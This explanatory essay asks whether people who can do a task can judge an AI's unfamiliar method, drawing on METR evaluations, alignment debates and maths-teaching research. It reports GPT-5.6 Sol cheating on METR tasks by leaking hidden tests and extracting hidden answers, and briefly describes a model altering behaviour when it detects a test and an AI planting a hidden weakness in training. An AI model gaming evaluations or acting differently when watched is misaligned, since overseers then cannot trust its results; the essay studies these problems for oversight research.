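# Whether being able to do a task is enough to judge an AI's unfamiliar way of doing it

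## What it means to judge someone else's solution

An evaluator is a person who judges whether a solution to a task is sound, such as a teacher marking homework, a programmer reviewing a colleague's code, or a referee reading a paper submitted to a journal. Institutions usually choose evaluators for their task competence, meaning their ability to produce a correct solution by at least one method. Most of the time the solution follows a method the evaluator also uses, so they can compare it line by line with their own. An unfamiliar method is one that the evaluator neither uses nor has learned. It may be flawed, or it may be sound and even better than the usual one, but the evaluator has no solution of their own that uses the same method to compare it with.

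An overseer is an evaluator whose judgement trains, approves or blocks an AI system. Overseers meet this problem during training and at approval. Developers train language models partly on human ratings. People score or compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. One wrong rating among many thousands has little effect on a model, but a mistake that most raters share, such as distrust of any method they did not learn at school, consistently skews the training. At approval, an engineer decides whether to merge code that an AI system wrote, or a mathematician decides whether to vouch for an AI-written proof, as several had to in 2026. Mistakes at this stage do more direct damage, because flawed work gets used or good work is wasted.

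Researchers discuss a related problem as scalable oversight, a term for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on work they could not judge reliably unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. Trouble could start even before the AI system becomes the better performer, because an overseer who does the task well may still be unable to judge a second way of doing it.

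### A score that depends on the method

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran into a question of method in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model itself takes.

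A program can score these tasks automatically with an outcome check, which judges a solution only by its final answer or measured result. A method check examines whether the steps that led to the result would work in other cases. METR (2026) needed both because GPT-5.6 Sol often got its result by what METR calls cheating, which means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In some runs, the model made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same basic set-up.

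The estimate swings widely with the treatment of these runs. Under METR's standard rule a cheating attempt counts as a failure, and the model's horizon comes out at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If the same attempts count as successes, the estimate passes 270 hours. METR also tried throwing them out, which left no data at all for several of the informative long tasks and gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. The model's behaviour is the same in all three calculations. METR regards none of the figures as a robust measurement, and it judged from other benchmark scores and the long-run trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication; METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

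According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models, keyword searches and staff first flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then check them and settle the score. The examples METR published are not very hard to judge once a reviewer has noticed what happened. Copying out the expected answer, for instance, would be useless on a real job, where nobody has stored the answer in advance. Judging is harder when a model reaches the result by a route that the task's designers neither thought of nor ruled out, because the reviewer then has to work out whether the route is an exploit or a good idea.

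Automatic scoring also stops being enough as tasks become more open-ended. In follow-up work, METR found that AI agents perform substantially worse when people score their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, relied further on human judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relayed the account from MIT Technology Review, one new task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff, whose opinion served as the score, considered none of the evaluations useful.

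### Five ways to subtract 168 from 307

School arithmetic is a clearer example because every reader can do it and check each step. *Content Knowledge for Teaching* (Ball, Thames and Phelps, 2007) uses the subtraction 307 − 168 to show what teachers have to figure out when they look at a pupil's written work.

Most adults learned to subtract 168 from 307 by borrowing. Eight is more than seven, so one of the three hundreds becomes ten tens, and one of those tens becomes ten ones. The top number is now 2 hundreds, 9 tens and 17 ones. Then 17 − 8 = 9, 9 − 6 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1, which gives 139.

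Now suppose that four pupils hand in the same answer with different working:

- One subtracts each column separately and lets the results go below zero: 7 − 8 = −1, 0 − 60 = −60 and 300 − 100 = 200. The total is 139.
- Another writes small 1s beside some of the digits in both numbers. Ball and colleagues print this working without explaining it, but the likely reading is that the pupil adds ten to both numbers in different columns. The top number gets ten extra ones, so 17 − 8 = 9. The bottom number gets one extra ten, so its 6 becomes a 7. The same trick one column along gives 10 − 7 = 3 and then 3 − 2 = 1.
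- A third counts up from the smaller number. From 168 it is 2 to 170, another 30 to 200 and another 107 to 307, and 2 + 30 + 107 = 139.
- The fourth takes 8 away from both numbers and solves 299 − 160, which needs no borrowing.

All four are sound. A teacher who knows only borrowing can confirm the 139 in every case, but cannot tell from this whether the pupil has a method that will work on the next problem. Ball and colleagues break the remaining work into three questions: what the pupil did, whether the reasoning is correct for this problem, and whether the approach would work in general.

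For the pupil who took away 8, the first question is easy, since she said what she did. The answers to the other two come from the fact that the difference between two numbers stays the same when both change by the same amount, so (a − c) − (b − c) = a − b for any c. The method is therefore valid for any pair of numbers, though it saves effort only if c is well chosen. The same fact justifies the small 1s, where both numbers go up by ten and then by a hundred. Changing both numbers by the same amount does not work for addition, where taking 8 from each would leave the total 16 too low.

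None of that reasoning is advanced, but borrowing doesn't require it. A person can borrow correctly for a lifetime without thinking about what happens to a difference when both numbers shift. Ball and colleagues write that people who know only the subtraction they learned at school will not find it straightforward to assess the alternatives, and they class the knowledge needed as distinct from the ability to get the answer. They base their argument about this example on an analysis of classroom work and do not report how many adults fail to see that the four methods are sound. The example therefore shows that judging the methods takes extra work, but not how often a competent adult would manage it.

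An evaluator who can answer the first question may also struggle with the second or the third. With the column of negative numbers, an evaluator may follow each line and still be unsure whether a pupil may treat the columns separately. With the small 1s, the difficulty comes earlier, because nothing on the page explains what the marks mean. Both difficulties are much larger with AI systems. A pupil's working covers a few lines, the pupil is there to explain it, and an experienced teacher has seen most of what eight-year-olds come up with. An AI system's working can run to thousands of lines, and no overseer has had decades to learn the methods it tends to use.

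### Right answers from flawed methods

A flawed method is easy to detect when it produces a wrong answer, as in two of the errors that Ball and colleagues discuss. One pupil takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column and writes 307 − 168 = 261. Another borrows from the hundreds, carries the one straight to the ones column, and writes 169. Anyone who can subtract can see that both answers are wrong, although finding out why takes longer.

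The first pupil will not always be so easy to catch. On 389 − 165 the same faulty rule gives the correct answer, 224, because each digit on top is larger than the one below it. The rule works whenever no borrowing is needed, which is the case for about a third of all subtractions with two three-digit numbers where the top number is at least as large as the bottom one. A teacher who sets one problem at random therefore has about a one in three chance of seeing a correct answer from a pupil who misunderstands subtraction. If the worksheet contains only problems without borrowing, the pupil gets full marks.

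A well-known example with fractions illustrates the same point with a method that rarely works. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is the correct simplification. But crossing out the twos in 12/24 also leaves 1/4, when the fraction equals 1/2.

An evaluator can use algebra to check when the pupil's method works. The fraction has the form (10a + b)/(10b + c), where a, b and c are digits and the pupil crosses out b. This equals a/c only if c(9a + b) = 10ab. For 16/64, both sides equal 60. For 12/24, the left side is 44 and the right side is 20. Excluding zeros and cases like 33/33, there are 720 fractions of this form, and the condition holds for four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

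A method that fails 716 times in 720 passes an outcome check on the first fraction. Trying more cases works well against an honest misunderstanding. A second fraction chosen at random would almost certainly expose the crossing-out, and five random subtractions would expose the faulty subtraction rule more than 99 times in 100. Much software testing relies on this idea, but it assumes that the test cases resemble the ones that will come up later and that whoever produced the solution could not see them in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the second assumption when it extracted information about its hidden tests. A larger hidden test suite would not have helped METR much if the model could read it. This is one reason that confidence gained from testing children in a classroom doesn't transfer well to AI, since a child who crosses out sixes is not trying to find out which fractions the teacher will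 set.

### Two ways to be wrong

An evaluator can make two kinds of mistake, which a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish. One is wrongful rejection, which means turning down a sound solution, as when a teacher marks the counting-up method of subtraction wrong because the class learned borrowing. The other is wrongful acceptance, which means approving a flawed solution, as when a teacher ticks 16/64 = 1/4 even though the student got it by cancelling the sixes.

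Take two evaluators who each judge the same 100 solutions, of which 50 are sound and 50 flawed. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound solutions accepted | 40 | 30 |
| Sound solutions rejected (wrongful rejections) | 10 | 20 |
| Flawed solutions accepted (wrongful acceptances) | 20 | 10 |
| Flawed solutions rejected | 30 | 40 |
| Correct verdicts out of 100 | 70 | 70 |

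Judges A and B are both right 70% of the time, but A accepts twice as many flawed solutions as B and rejects half as many sound ones.

By the usual measure in signal detection theory, A and B are equally good at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, and A is more lenient. Psychologists use this theory to study judgements of this sort because it separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily the person says yes. It measures the first with d′, which equals z(share of sound solutions accepted) − z(share of flawed solutions accepted), where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. For A this is z(0.8) − z(0.4), or about 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09. For B it is z(0.6) − z(0.2), or about 0.25 + 0.84, which is also 1.09. B's lower rate of accepting flawed solutions therefore doesn't show that B understands flaws better. If A were stricter, A would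 wrongly accept fewer flawed solutions but wrongly reject more sound ones. To reduce both kinds of error, A would have to get better at telling sound solutions from flawed ones.

Which of the two evaluators is the better overseer depends partly on how many of the AI system's solutions are sound. Suppose each evaluator continues to accept sound and flawed solutions at the same rates. If 90 solutions in 100 are sound, A judges 78 correctly and B judges 62. If only 10 in 100 are sound, A judges 62 correctly and B judges 78. Even then, B accepts 6 sound solutions and 18 flawed ones, so three quarters of what B approves is flawed.

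Wrongly accepting a solution and wrongly rejecting one also have different consequences. Someone who approves changes to a hospital's dosing software should put up with many wrongful rejections to avoid one wrongful acceptance. Someone sifting hundreds of suggested proof ideas can accept more doubtful ones, because each will get a careful check later. In training, both mistakes affect what the model learns, because accepting a flawed method rewards the model for using it, and rejecting a sound method teaches the model to avoid it.

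Evaluators who cannot follow a method can fall back on one of two simple policies. They can reject every method they do not recognise, which keeps them from accepting an unsound one but also means rejecting every sound one. Or they can accept any method that gives the right answer, which means passing all four pupils who found 139 but also the one who crossed out the sixes.

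## The view that being able to do a task is enough to judge it

Both policies are crude, and many people would expect a competent evaluator to do better than either. They think anyone who can do a task can also judge how someone else did it. They reason that checking an answer is easier than finding one, that a competent person can always solve the problem again and compare, and that recognising a right answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. Jan Leike applies this kind of reasoning to the supervision of AI systems. He has worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

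### Checking a factor and finding one

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes more work than checking the answer. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order, starting with 2, 3 and 5, will fail 22 times before reaching 83, which works. Confirming the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The gap is far larger for the product of two 1,000-digit primes, an example Cook (2024) gives in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes a split second, but recovering them from the product is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on this difference.

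The check works however the solver found the factors. A solver might notice that 8,051 = 8,100 − 49 = 90² − 7². Since a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), this gives 83 × 97 without a search. An evaluator who has never seen the trick can confirm the answer as easily as one who uses it every day. On problems like this, the evaluator doesn't have to judge the method, so it doesn't matter if the method is unfamiliar.

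NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every true "yes" has a certificate, meaning evidence that a computer can check quickly, and no certificate passes the check when the true answer is "no". "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. For example, "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" belongs to NP, and 83 is a certificate. P, a class within NP, contains the questions that a computer can answer from scratch within the same kind of limit. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find.

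This is weaker support for the general view than it may seem. A problem is in NP only if its solutions are easy to check, so NP is not evidence that solutions are easy to check in general. The check is also easy only if someone supplies the certificate. An evaluator told only that 8,051 has a factor below 90 must search for it.

Another limit is that NP guarantees certificates only for "yes" answers. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether an electronic circuit with a few hundred input switches ever gives a wrong output. A single setting of the switches that produces one proves that it does. But the reviewer usually hopes to learn that the circuit never fails, and nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would prove this for every correct circuit. Code review has the same asymmetry. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike points out that it is much easier to judge whether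 a suspected bug is real than to find it, which is why he wants AI models to point out possible bugs to human reviewers.

Many everyday tasks are also easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the examples of sudoku puzzles and websites like Instagram, which take a team of engineers years to build but which any layperson can quickly check. He adds that people can make checking easier by preparing an answer key or good test cases in advance. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it.

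How easy it is to check Instagram depends on what the check is for. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely or will fail with ten times as many users. Wei himself lists tasks that are no easier to check than to do. Following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. The data-processing example is close to evaluating an unfamiliar method, since most of the work is figuring out what the other person did.

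### Solving the problem again

An evaluator who can do the task can check an AI's answer without a certificate, by solving the problem themselves and comparing the two answers. A match is more convincing when the AI used an unfamiliar method, because different methods are less likely to lead to the same mistake.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this check can be. Suppose that an evaluator and an AI system each solve 90% of problems correctly, that their mistakes are independent, and that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer one time in ten. Both will be right on 81% of problems, and they will agree on a wrong answer on only 0.1%. When they agree, the answer is right about 99.9% of the time.

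The evaluator gets much less help on the remaining 18.9% of problems, where the answers differ. The AI system alone is right on 9% of all problems, the evaluator alone is right on another 9%, and neither is right on 0.9%. An evaluator who always trusts their own answer when the two differ will reject a correct solution in nearly half of these cases. To do better, they have to recheck their own work or find the mistake in the AI system's, which requires examining its method.

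To compare answers, the evaluator also has to do the whole task, so this check is practical only for a sample of an AI system's work. A match confirms only one answer. The pupil who crosses out sixes would pass on 16/64 but fail on most other fractions. The natural next step is to test many cases.

### What 300 passed tests can show

Suppose that a program fails on a share p of all inputs and that someone tests it on n inputs chosen at random. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how large p could be without making a clean run very surprising, statisticians often set this chance at 5%:

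(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tests with no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. More exactly, a program that fails on 1% or more of inputs would pass all 300 tests less than 5% of the time.

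That might be good enough for a chat assistant, but it would not be for software that controls a radiotherapy machine. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million takes about three million passes in a row.

The bound also covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099, so it will pass any number of tests from that range. It will fail on 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Even if the tester draws years at random from a full 400-year cycle, the program has about a one in ten chance of passing 300 tests, because it is wrong on only 3 of the 400 years, or 0.75%.

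Someone who knows the full rule would skip the random tests and try 2100. But choosing that test requires knowing where leap-year rules tend to fail, and people who have only needed the four-year rule may not know that. An evaluator faced with an unfamiliar method may likewise not know which inputs would expose its errors.

### Grading other people's grammar

Psychologists have some evidence that doing a task and judging it draw on the same skills. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested people on humour, grammar and logic across four studies and asked them to estimate how well they had done. Participants in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argue that people who lack a skill make mistakes and, for the same reason, cannot recognise them.

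Their third study is the most relevant to evaluators because participants judged other people's work. Weak and strong scorers on a grammar test graded tests that others had completed, and the weak scorers graded less accurately. Seeing these answers led the strong scorers to raise their estimates of their own rank, since they could tell that many were wrong, but the weak scorers kept their inflated estimates.

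Critics dispute the finding about self-assessment. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, attribute the pattern to the limits of the scale, because a person near the bottom has little room to guess too low. Others attribute it to regression to the mean, the tendency of people picked for an extreme result on one measure to score closer to average on another. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness*, a later paper on self-assessment, counts the third and fourth studies as evidence against that explanation. The dispute matters less here than it seems, because how accurately someone grades another person's test doesn't depend on how they rate themselves, and regression to the mean would shrink the difference between weak and strong graders, not create it.

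The grading result supports the claim that being able to do a task helps someone judge it, but it is weaker evidence that this ability is enough, because a grammar test leaves little room for unfamiliar methods. A grader who knows the rule can answer each question themselves and compare, so grading the test is almost the same as taking it. Judging a long piece of reasoning that reaches the right answer by an unfamiliar method is a different activity, whether a person or an AI produced it.

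### Leike's case for evaluation

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) described a plan for AI systems to do much of alignment research while people concentrated on evaluating it. The plan depends on evaluation being easier than generation, which he argued is true across many fields. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play at that level. Shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Companies evaluate employees in a small fraction of the time the employees spend working, and if they learned nothing from this, promotions and firings would be close to random.

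Leike's academic example comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that had separate committees review the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Even so, the committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random, roughly the conference's usual share, would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). The real committees' agreement rate was about two fifths of the way from that level to perfect agreement, so the reviews contained a real but modest signal. Committees can also agree without being accurate. If most reviewers distrust an unfamiliar method, both committees will reject it, which raises the agreement rate.

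Leike says the examples make it more plausible, but do not prove, that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. He adds that if it were no easier, people would be in trouble even without AI, because a human researcher who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to find the solution again. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said the principle holds for many tasks that people care about, including alignment research.

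He also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature. Shoppers cannot tell whether a food supplement matches its label, because checking takes laboratory equipment. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. For instance, a malicious AI system could plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and an evaluator who didn't know this was possible would find nothing wrong with the training code.

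Leike leaves open whether code is easier to evaluate than to write when the evaluator cannot run it. This matters for oversight because the overseer may be trying to decide whether to run code from an untrusted AI system. Leike writes that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it, and he refers to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science.

### Why no general test for correct programs exists

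Under Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property concerns the program's behaviour rather than its code and some programs have it while others lack it. Giving the correct answer on every input is one such property.

Adding two whole numbers is enough to see why. Writing a correct program takes one line, which returns a + b. Now suppose that someone had a checker that could take any program and determine whether it adds correctly on all inputs. They could give it a program that works as follows:

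1. Run some other program, P, and ignore whatever it produces.
2. Return a + b.

If P eventually finishes, this program adds correctly, but if P runs for ever, the program never gets to the second step and gives no answer. The checker's verdict would therefore show whether P finishes. Since P could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

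Writing an addition program is therefore trivial, but no method can correctly judge every program that someone might submit. The theorem doesn't make any particular program impossible to check. Most programmers could confirm the one-line version at a glance, and many longer programs have been proved correct.

### Not knowing what to look for

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks that checking is hard in most of life, well beyond computer programs. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) contrasts his outlook with that of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who, as Wentworth understands him, believes that checking solutions is generally easy. As evidence, Wentworth expects that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, such as his desk or refrigerator, he would usually find flaws that would have been worth paying to avoid. He would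 have missed them when he bought it because he didn't know what to look for, and manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice.

Wentworth expects the same when people delegate alignment research to AI systems. He thinks the work will be bad in important ways that nobody thought to check. He gives Christiano's view almost no chance of being right, though he thinks outsourcing most alignment work to AI still has some chance of success.

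His evidence is informal, and one reader reported the opposite experience, that learning more about popular products mostly revealed clever features they had missed. Replying to another reader's question, Wentworth gave an example closer to AI oversight, in which a company outsources part of an app and gets back a large chunk of C code. Formal verification can in principle establish that the code does what the company wants, but stating what the company wants precisely enough can take as much work as writing the code. Another comment explained that writing code can be easier than checking it because writers can stick to the kinds of code they understand, while reviewers have to check whatever they receive.

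In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, one participant objected that Wentworth was attacking the wrong claim, because evaluation can be easier than generation without being easy. Suppose that a paper takes 1,000 hours to write and 100 hours to check thoroughly. Checking takes a tenth as long as writing, so Leike's principle holds, but a reviewer who spends 12 hours will still miss things. Similarly, a refrigerator with a hidden fault is a counterexample only if building a better one is easier than finding the fault.

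The objection preserves the principle but leaves it less useful to an overseer, who needs to know whether their verdict is reliable. Knowing that the work would have been harder to produce helps little with that. A sceptical participant made the related point that if people's survival depends on an AI system having some property that nobody can verify, it doesn't help much that everything else about the system is easy to check.

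### Sending it back

Defenders of evaluation answer both Rice's theorem and Wentworth by arguing that, in practice, the overseer doesn't have to accept every solution. An overseer who receives the adding program that first runs P can send it back and ask for a version without that step. According to one reply to Wentworth, a good code reviewer asks for an explanation or a simpler version when something is too hard to follow. An overseer can go further and accept only work in an easily checked form, such as code whose loops clearly end or a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. Many websites similarly accept a few simple formatting commands from users but refuse arbitrary web code, because it is hard to tell whether such code is harmless.

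This is a good answer when evaluators know that they don't understand. The same reply to Wentworth describes a more dangerous situation, in which the evaluator feels sure but has overlooked something. Its writer expects this to be rare with a good evaluator, but Wentworth argues that people often don't know what they are missing. The policy offers no protection in that situation, because an evaluator who feels sure has no reason to send anything back.

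Refusal can also lead the overseer to reject sound methods. If the AI system can rewrite its solution in a form the overseer can check, refusal only adds some work, but otherwise the overseer rejects a method that may be sound. During training, repeated refusals would also push the system towards methods that people already know. A cautious developer might welcome that, but would lose some of the benefit of a system that can find new methods.

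### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others, which makes the question less all-or-nothing. Leike (2026) comes close to saying that task competence is enough. He writes in *Alignment is not solved* that people will be able to read and understand the work of a human-level automated alignment researcher because "it's our domain of expertise after all". He limits the claim to systems at about human level. Once models are so capable that people no longer understand what they do on many tasks, he expects many current approaches to stop working in the same way. He also reports little progress on difficult tasks without clear criteria for success, although his team spent a good part of 2025 on them.

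The restriction to human level leaves a gap in the argument, because an AI system can be about as good as people overall and still work in ways that people don't, just as two chess players of equal strength can have very different styles. Whether an expert can follow such a system's work depends on its methods as well as its performance.

A few months later, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute raised this problem in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They argue that an AI system's errors could be harder to catch than a human colleague's even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. The remaining errors may also look unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. They argue that future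 errors could be harder to catch, but they don't test how often expert reviewers miss such errors.

In one of their examples, a research agent writes a test of whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and puts the word "scheming" in the file name. If the model under test can see the file name, it may realise what the test is for and change its behaviour. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a reviewer who has written many such tests may never have needed to check for it.

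## The view that judging needs knowledge of its own

The reviewer in that last example can design a good test but doesn't know which mistakes an AI system makes when it designs one. Education researchers have studied a similar gap in teachers for forty years. Many of them think teachers must be able to do the mathematics they teach, but that judging a pupil's unusual method also takes knowledge that people who only do mathematics rarely need. If they are right, evaluators chosen for their task competence may lack some of the knowledge they need to judge an unfamiliar method.

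### Knowing a subject for oneself

Lee Shulman, an education researcher at Stanford University, gave the idea its best-known form in an address to the American Educational Research Association. *Those Who Understand* (Shulman, 1986) compares two ways American states had decided who was fit to teach. California's 1875 examination for elementary teachers gave only 50 of its 1,000 points to the theory and practice of teaching, and most of the rest tested subjects such as arithmetic and grammar. By the 1980s, the emphasis had reversed. One state that Shulman advised proposed to evaluate teachers on planning, classroom management and cultural awareness, with no category for knowledge of the subject they taught.

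Shulman thought both approaches missed the knowledge that connects a subject to the people learning it. He separated knowing a subject for oneself from knowing it in order to teach it, and called the second pedagogical content knowledge. It includes knowing good examples and explanations of a topic, and knowing the misconceptions pupils bring to it. A biology graduate may understand photosynthesis well and still not know what twelve-year-olds usually get wrong about it.

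He also thought ordinary subject knowledge should include more than correct answers. A teacher should know why a claim is true and when the reasons for believing it would fail. Shulman asked whether we would trust a physician who knew only one way to treat a type of infectious disease. He was writing about teachers who know only one set of classroom materials, but the comparison also fits evaluators, because a physician who knows only one treatment can't tell whether a colleague's different prescription is a mistake or an improvement.

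Shulman's address was mainly an argument and a research plan. His group had not yet finished its first year of following new teachers, so he had little evidence about how often people who knew a subject well lacked the other knowledge needed to teach it.

### Extra knowledge that is still mathematics

Ball and colleagues looked for this knowledge in records of one third-grade class over a whole school year, including videotapes of the lessons, the pupils' written work and the teacher's notes. For each thing the teacher did, they asked what mathematics it required. They were surprised by how much of the extra knowledge was purely mathematical. For instance, working out whether a pupil's method will always succeed requires no knowledge of children or teaching, but university mathematics courses rarely prepare people for it.

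They therefore divided Shulman's subject knowledge into common and specialised content knowledge, and his pedagogical content knowledge into knowledge of students and knowledge of teaching. They wrote test questions for each kind.

| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | A question from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Common content knowledge | Mathematics that people also use outside teaching | Is 0 an even number? |
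| Specialised content knowledge | Mathematics that teaching requires and other work rarely does | Which of three stories fits 1¼ ÷ ½? |
| Knowledge of content and students | How pupils tend to think about a topic | How likely are young pupils to write 405 for forty-five? |
| Knowledge of content and teaching | How to present a topic | Is a tape measure good for teaching place value? |

The question about 1¼ ÷ ½ is harder than it looks because one of the wrong stories gives the right number. In one story, two families share 1¼ pies, which means dividing by 2. In another, someone doubles $1.25, which means multiplying by 2. In the third, a cook needs 1¼ cups of butter and wants to know how many half-cup sticks that is. Only the butter story fits, because the cook has to find how many halves there are in 1¼. But doubling 1.25 gives 2.5, which is also the answer to 1¼ ÷ ½, so someone who compares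 only the numbers would accept the money story.

Advanced study doesn't guarantee this kind of knowledge. Ball and colleagues describe a student teacher, Ms. Daniels, who had taken two years of calculus, courses in proof and modern algebra, and four computer science courses. When a child asked her why you divide fractions by turning the second one upside down and multiplying, she couldn't explain it, though she could do the division. One explanation is that dividing a number by 2/3 means finding how many two-thirds fit into it. One and a half of them fit into each whole, so the answer is the number times 3/2.

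An overseer doesn't have to teach anyone, so knowing how to present a topic matters little. Specialised content knowledge matters most for judging a method, followed by knowledge of how the solver tends to think. Ball, Thames and Phelps (2008) count noticing a wrong answer as common content knowledge, and working out the nature of an unfamiliar error as specialised content knowledge. But a teacher who has seen many pupils make the same error may recognise it without analysing it.

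The boundaries between the categories are blurred. Ball and colleagues were unsure, for example, whether it takes common or specialised knowledge to see that a drawing of two partly shaded circles shows ⅝ of 2. Ruthven, in *Conceptualising mathematical knowledge in teaching*, adds that real teaching problems mix mathematical and teaching considerations so thoroughly that their solutions often don't fit any one category. This is a good reason not to rely much on the labels, but an overseer still needs to know whether people who can do a task lack knowledge they need to judge it.

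### Three ways to multiply 35 by 25

Ball, Heather Hill and Hyman Bass print another of the specialised questions in American Educator's *Knowing Mathematics for Teaching* (2005). Three pupils multiply 35 by 25 and all get 875, but their working differs:

- One adds 175 and 700.
- Another writes 125, then 75 one column further left so that it stands for 750, and adds them.
- The third adds 25, 150, 100 and 600.

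The teacher has to say whether each method would work for any two whole numbers. Common content knowledge is enough to confirm the 875, but the rest depends on knowing why the usual procedure works. Most people learned to multiply 35 by 5, which gives 175, and then by 2, which gives 70, and to write the 70 one place to the left. The second step really multiplies by 20, and the shift turns 70 into 700. The procedure splits 25 into 5 and 20:

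35 × 25 = 35 × 5 + 35 × 20 = 175 + 700

An evaluator who understands this can ask whether a pupil split a different number. Splitting 35 instead gives 25 × 5 + 25 × 30, or 125 + 750. Splitting both numbers gives the four products in the longest working: 5 × 5, 5 × 30, 20 × 5 and 20 × 30. All three methods always work because every whole number can be split into ones, tens and so on, but an evaluator who knows the shift only as a rule has no reason to expect this.

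Knowing more than one way to represent a multiplication also helps. Ball, Hill and Bass draw a rectangle 35 units long and 25 wide, whose area is 875. Cutting the length into 30 and 5 and the width into 20 and 5 makes four pieces, with areas of 600, 100, 150 and 25. Joining the pieces lengthwise makes strips of 700 and 175, and joining them widthwise makes 750 and 125. The picture shows that the three pupils did the same calculation but grouped the parts differently.

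Suppose a fourth pupil writes only 900 − 25 = 875. The rectangle helps less here, and an evaluator who knows only methods that add up parts may not be able to follow the working. Someone who knows a wider range of methods can think of at least two sound explanations. The pupil may have worked out that 36 × 25 = 900 and taken away one 25. Or the pupil may have noticed that 35 and 25 are both 5 away from 30 and calculated 30² − 5², the same trick used to factor 8,051.

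The pupil may instead wrongly believe that the way to multiply two numbers equally far from a multiple of ten is always to square that multiple and subtract 25. This works for 35 × 25, 45 × 35 and 75 × 65, because the numbers in each pair are 10 apart. It fails for 32 × 28, where the correct answer is 30² − 2² = 896 but the pupil's rule gives 875. An evaluator who sets 45 × 35 as a second problem will not learn which method the pupil used. To choose a better problem, the evaluator must know when the rule fails.

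Experience with pupils' errors can shorten the search. Ball, Hill and Bass give two wrong answers to 35 × 25. A pupil who gets 245 forgot to shift the 70 and added it to 175. The answer 1,055 is harder to explain. This pupil multiplies 5 by 5, writes down 5 and carries 2, then adds the 2 to the 3 before multiplying by 5. That gives 25 instead of 17, so the first line becomes 255. The same mistake turns the 700 on the second line into 800, and 255 + 800 = 1,055.

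A teacher who has seen this mistake before may recognise it quickly, while someone else has to reconstruct it from the digits. The experienced teacher also knows that the next problem has to involve carrying to show whether the mistake has gone away. The pupil would get 21 × 32 right even without having corrected the mistake, because that problem involves no carrying.

### Judging another country's subtraction

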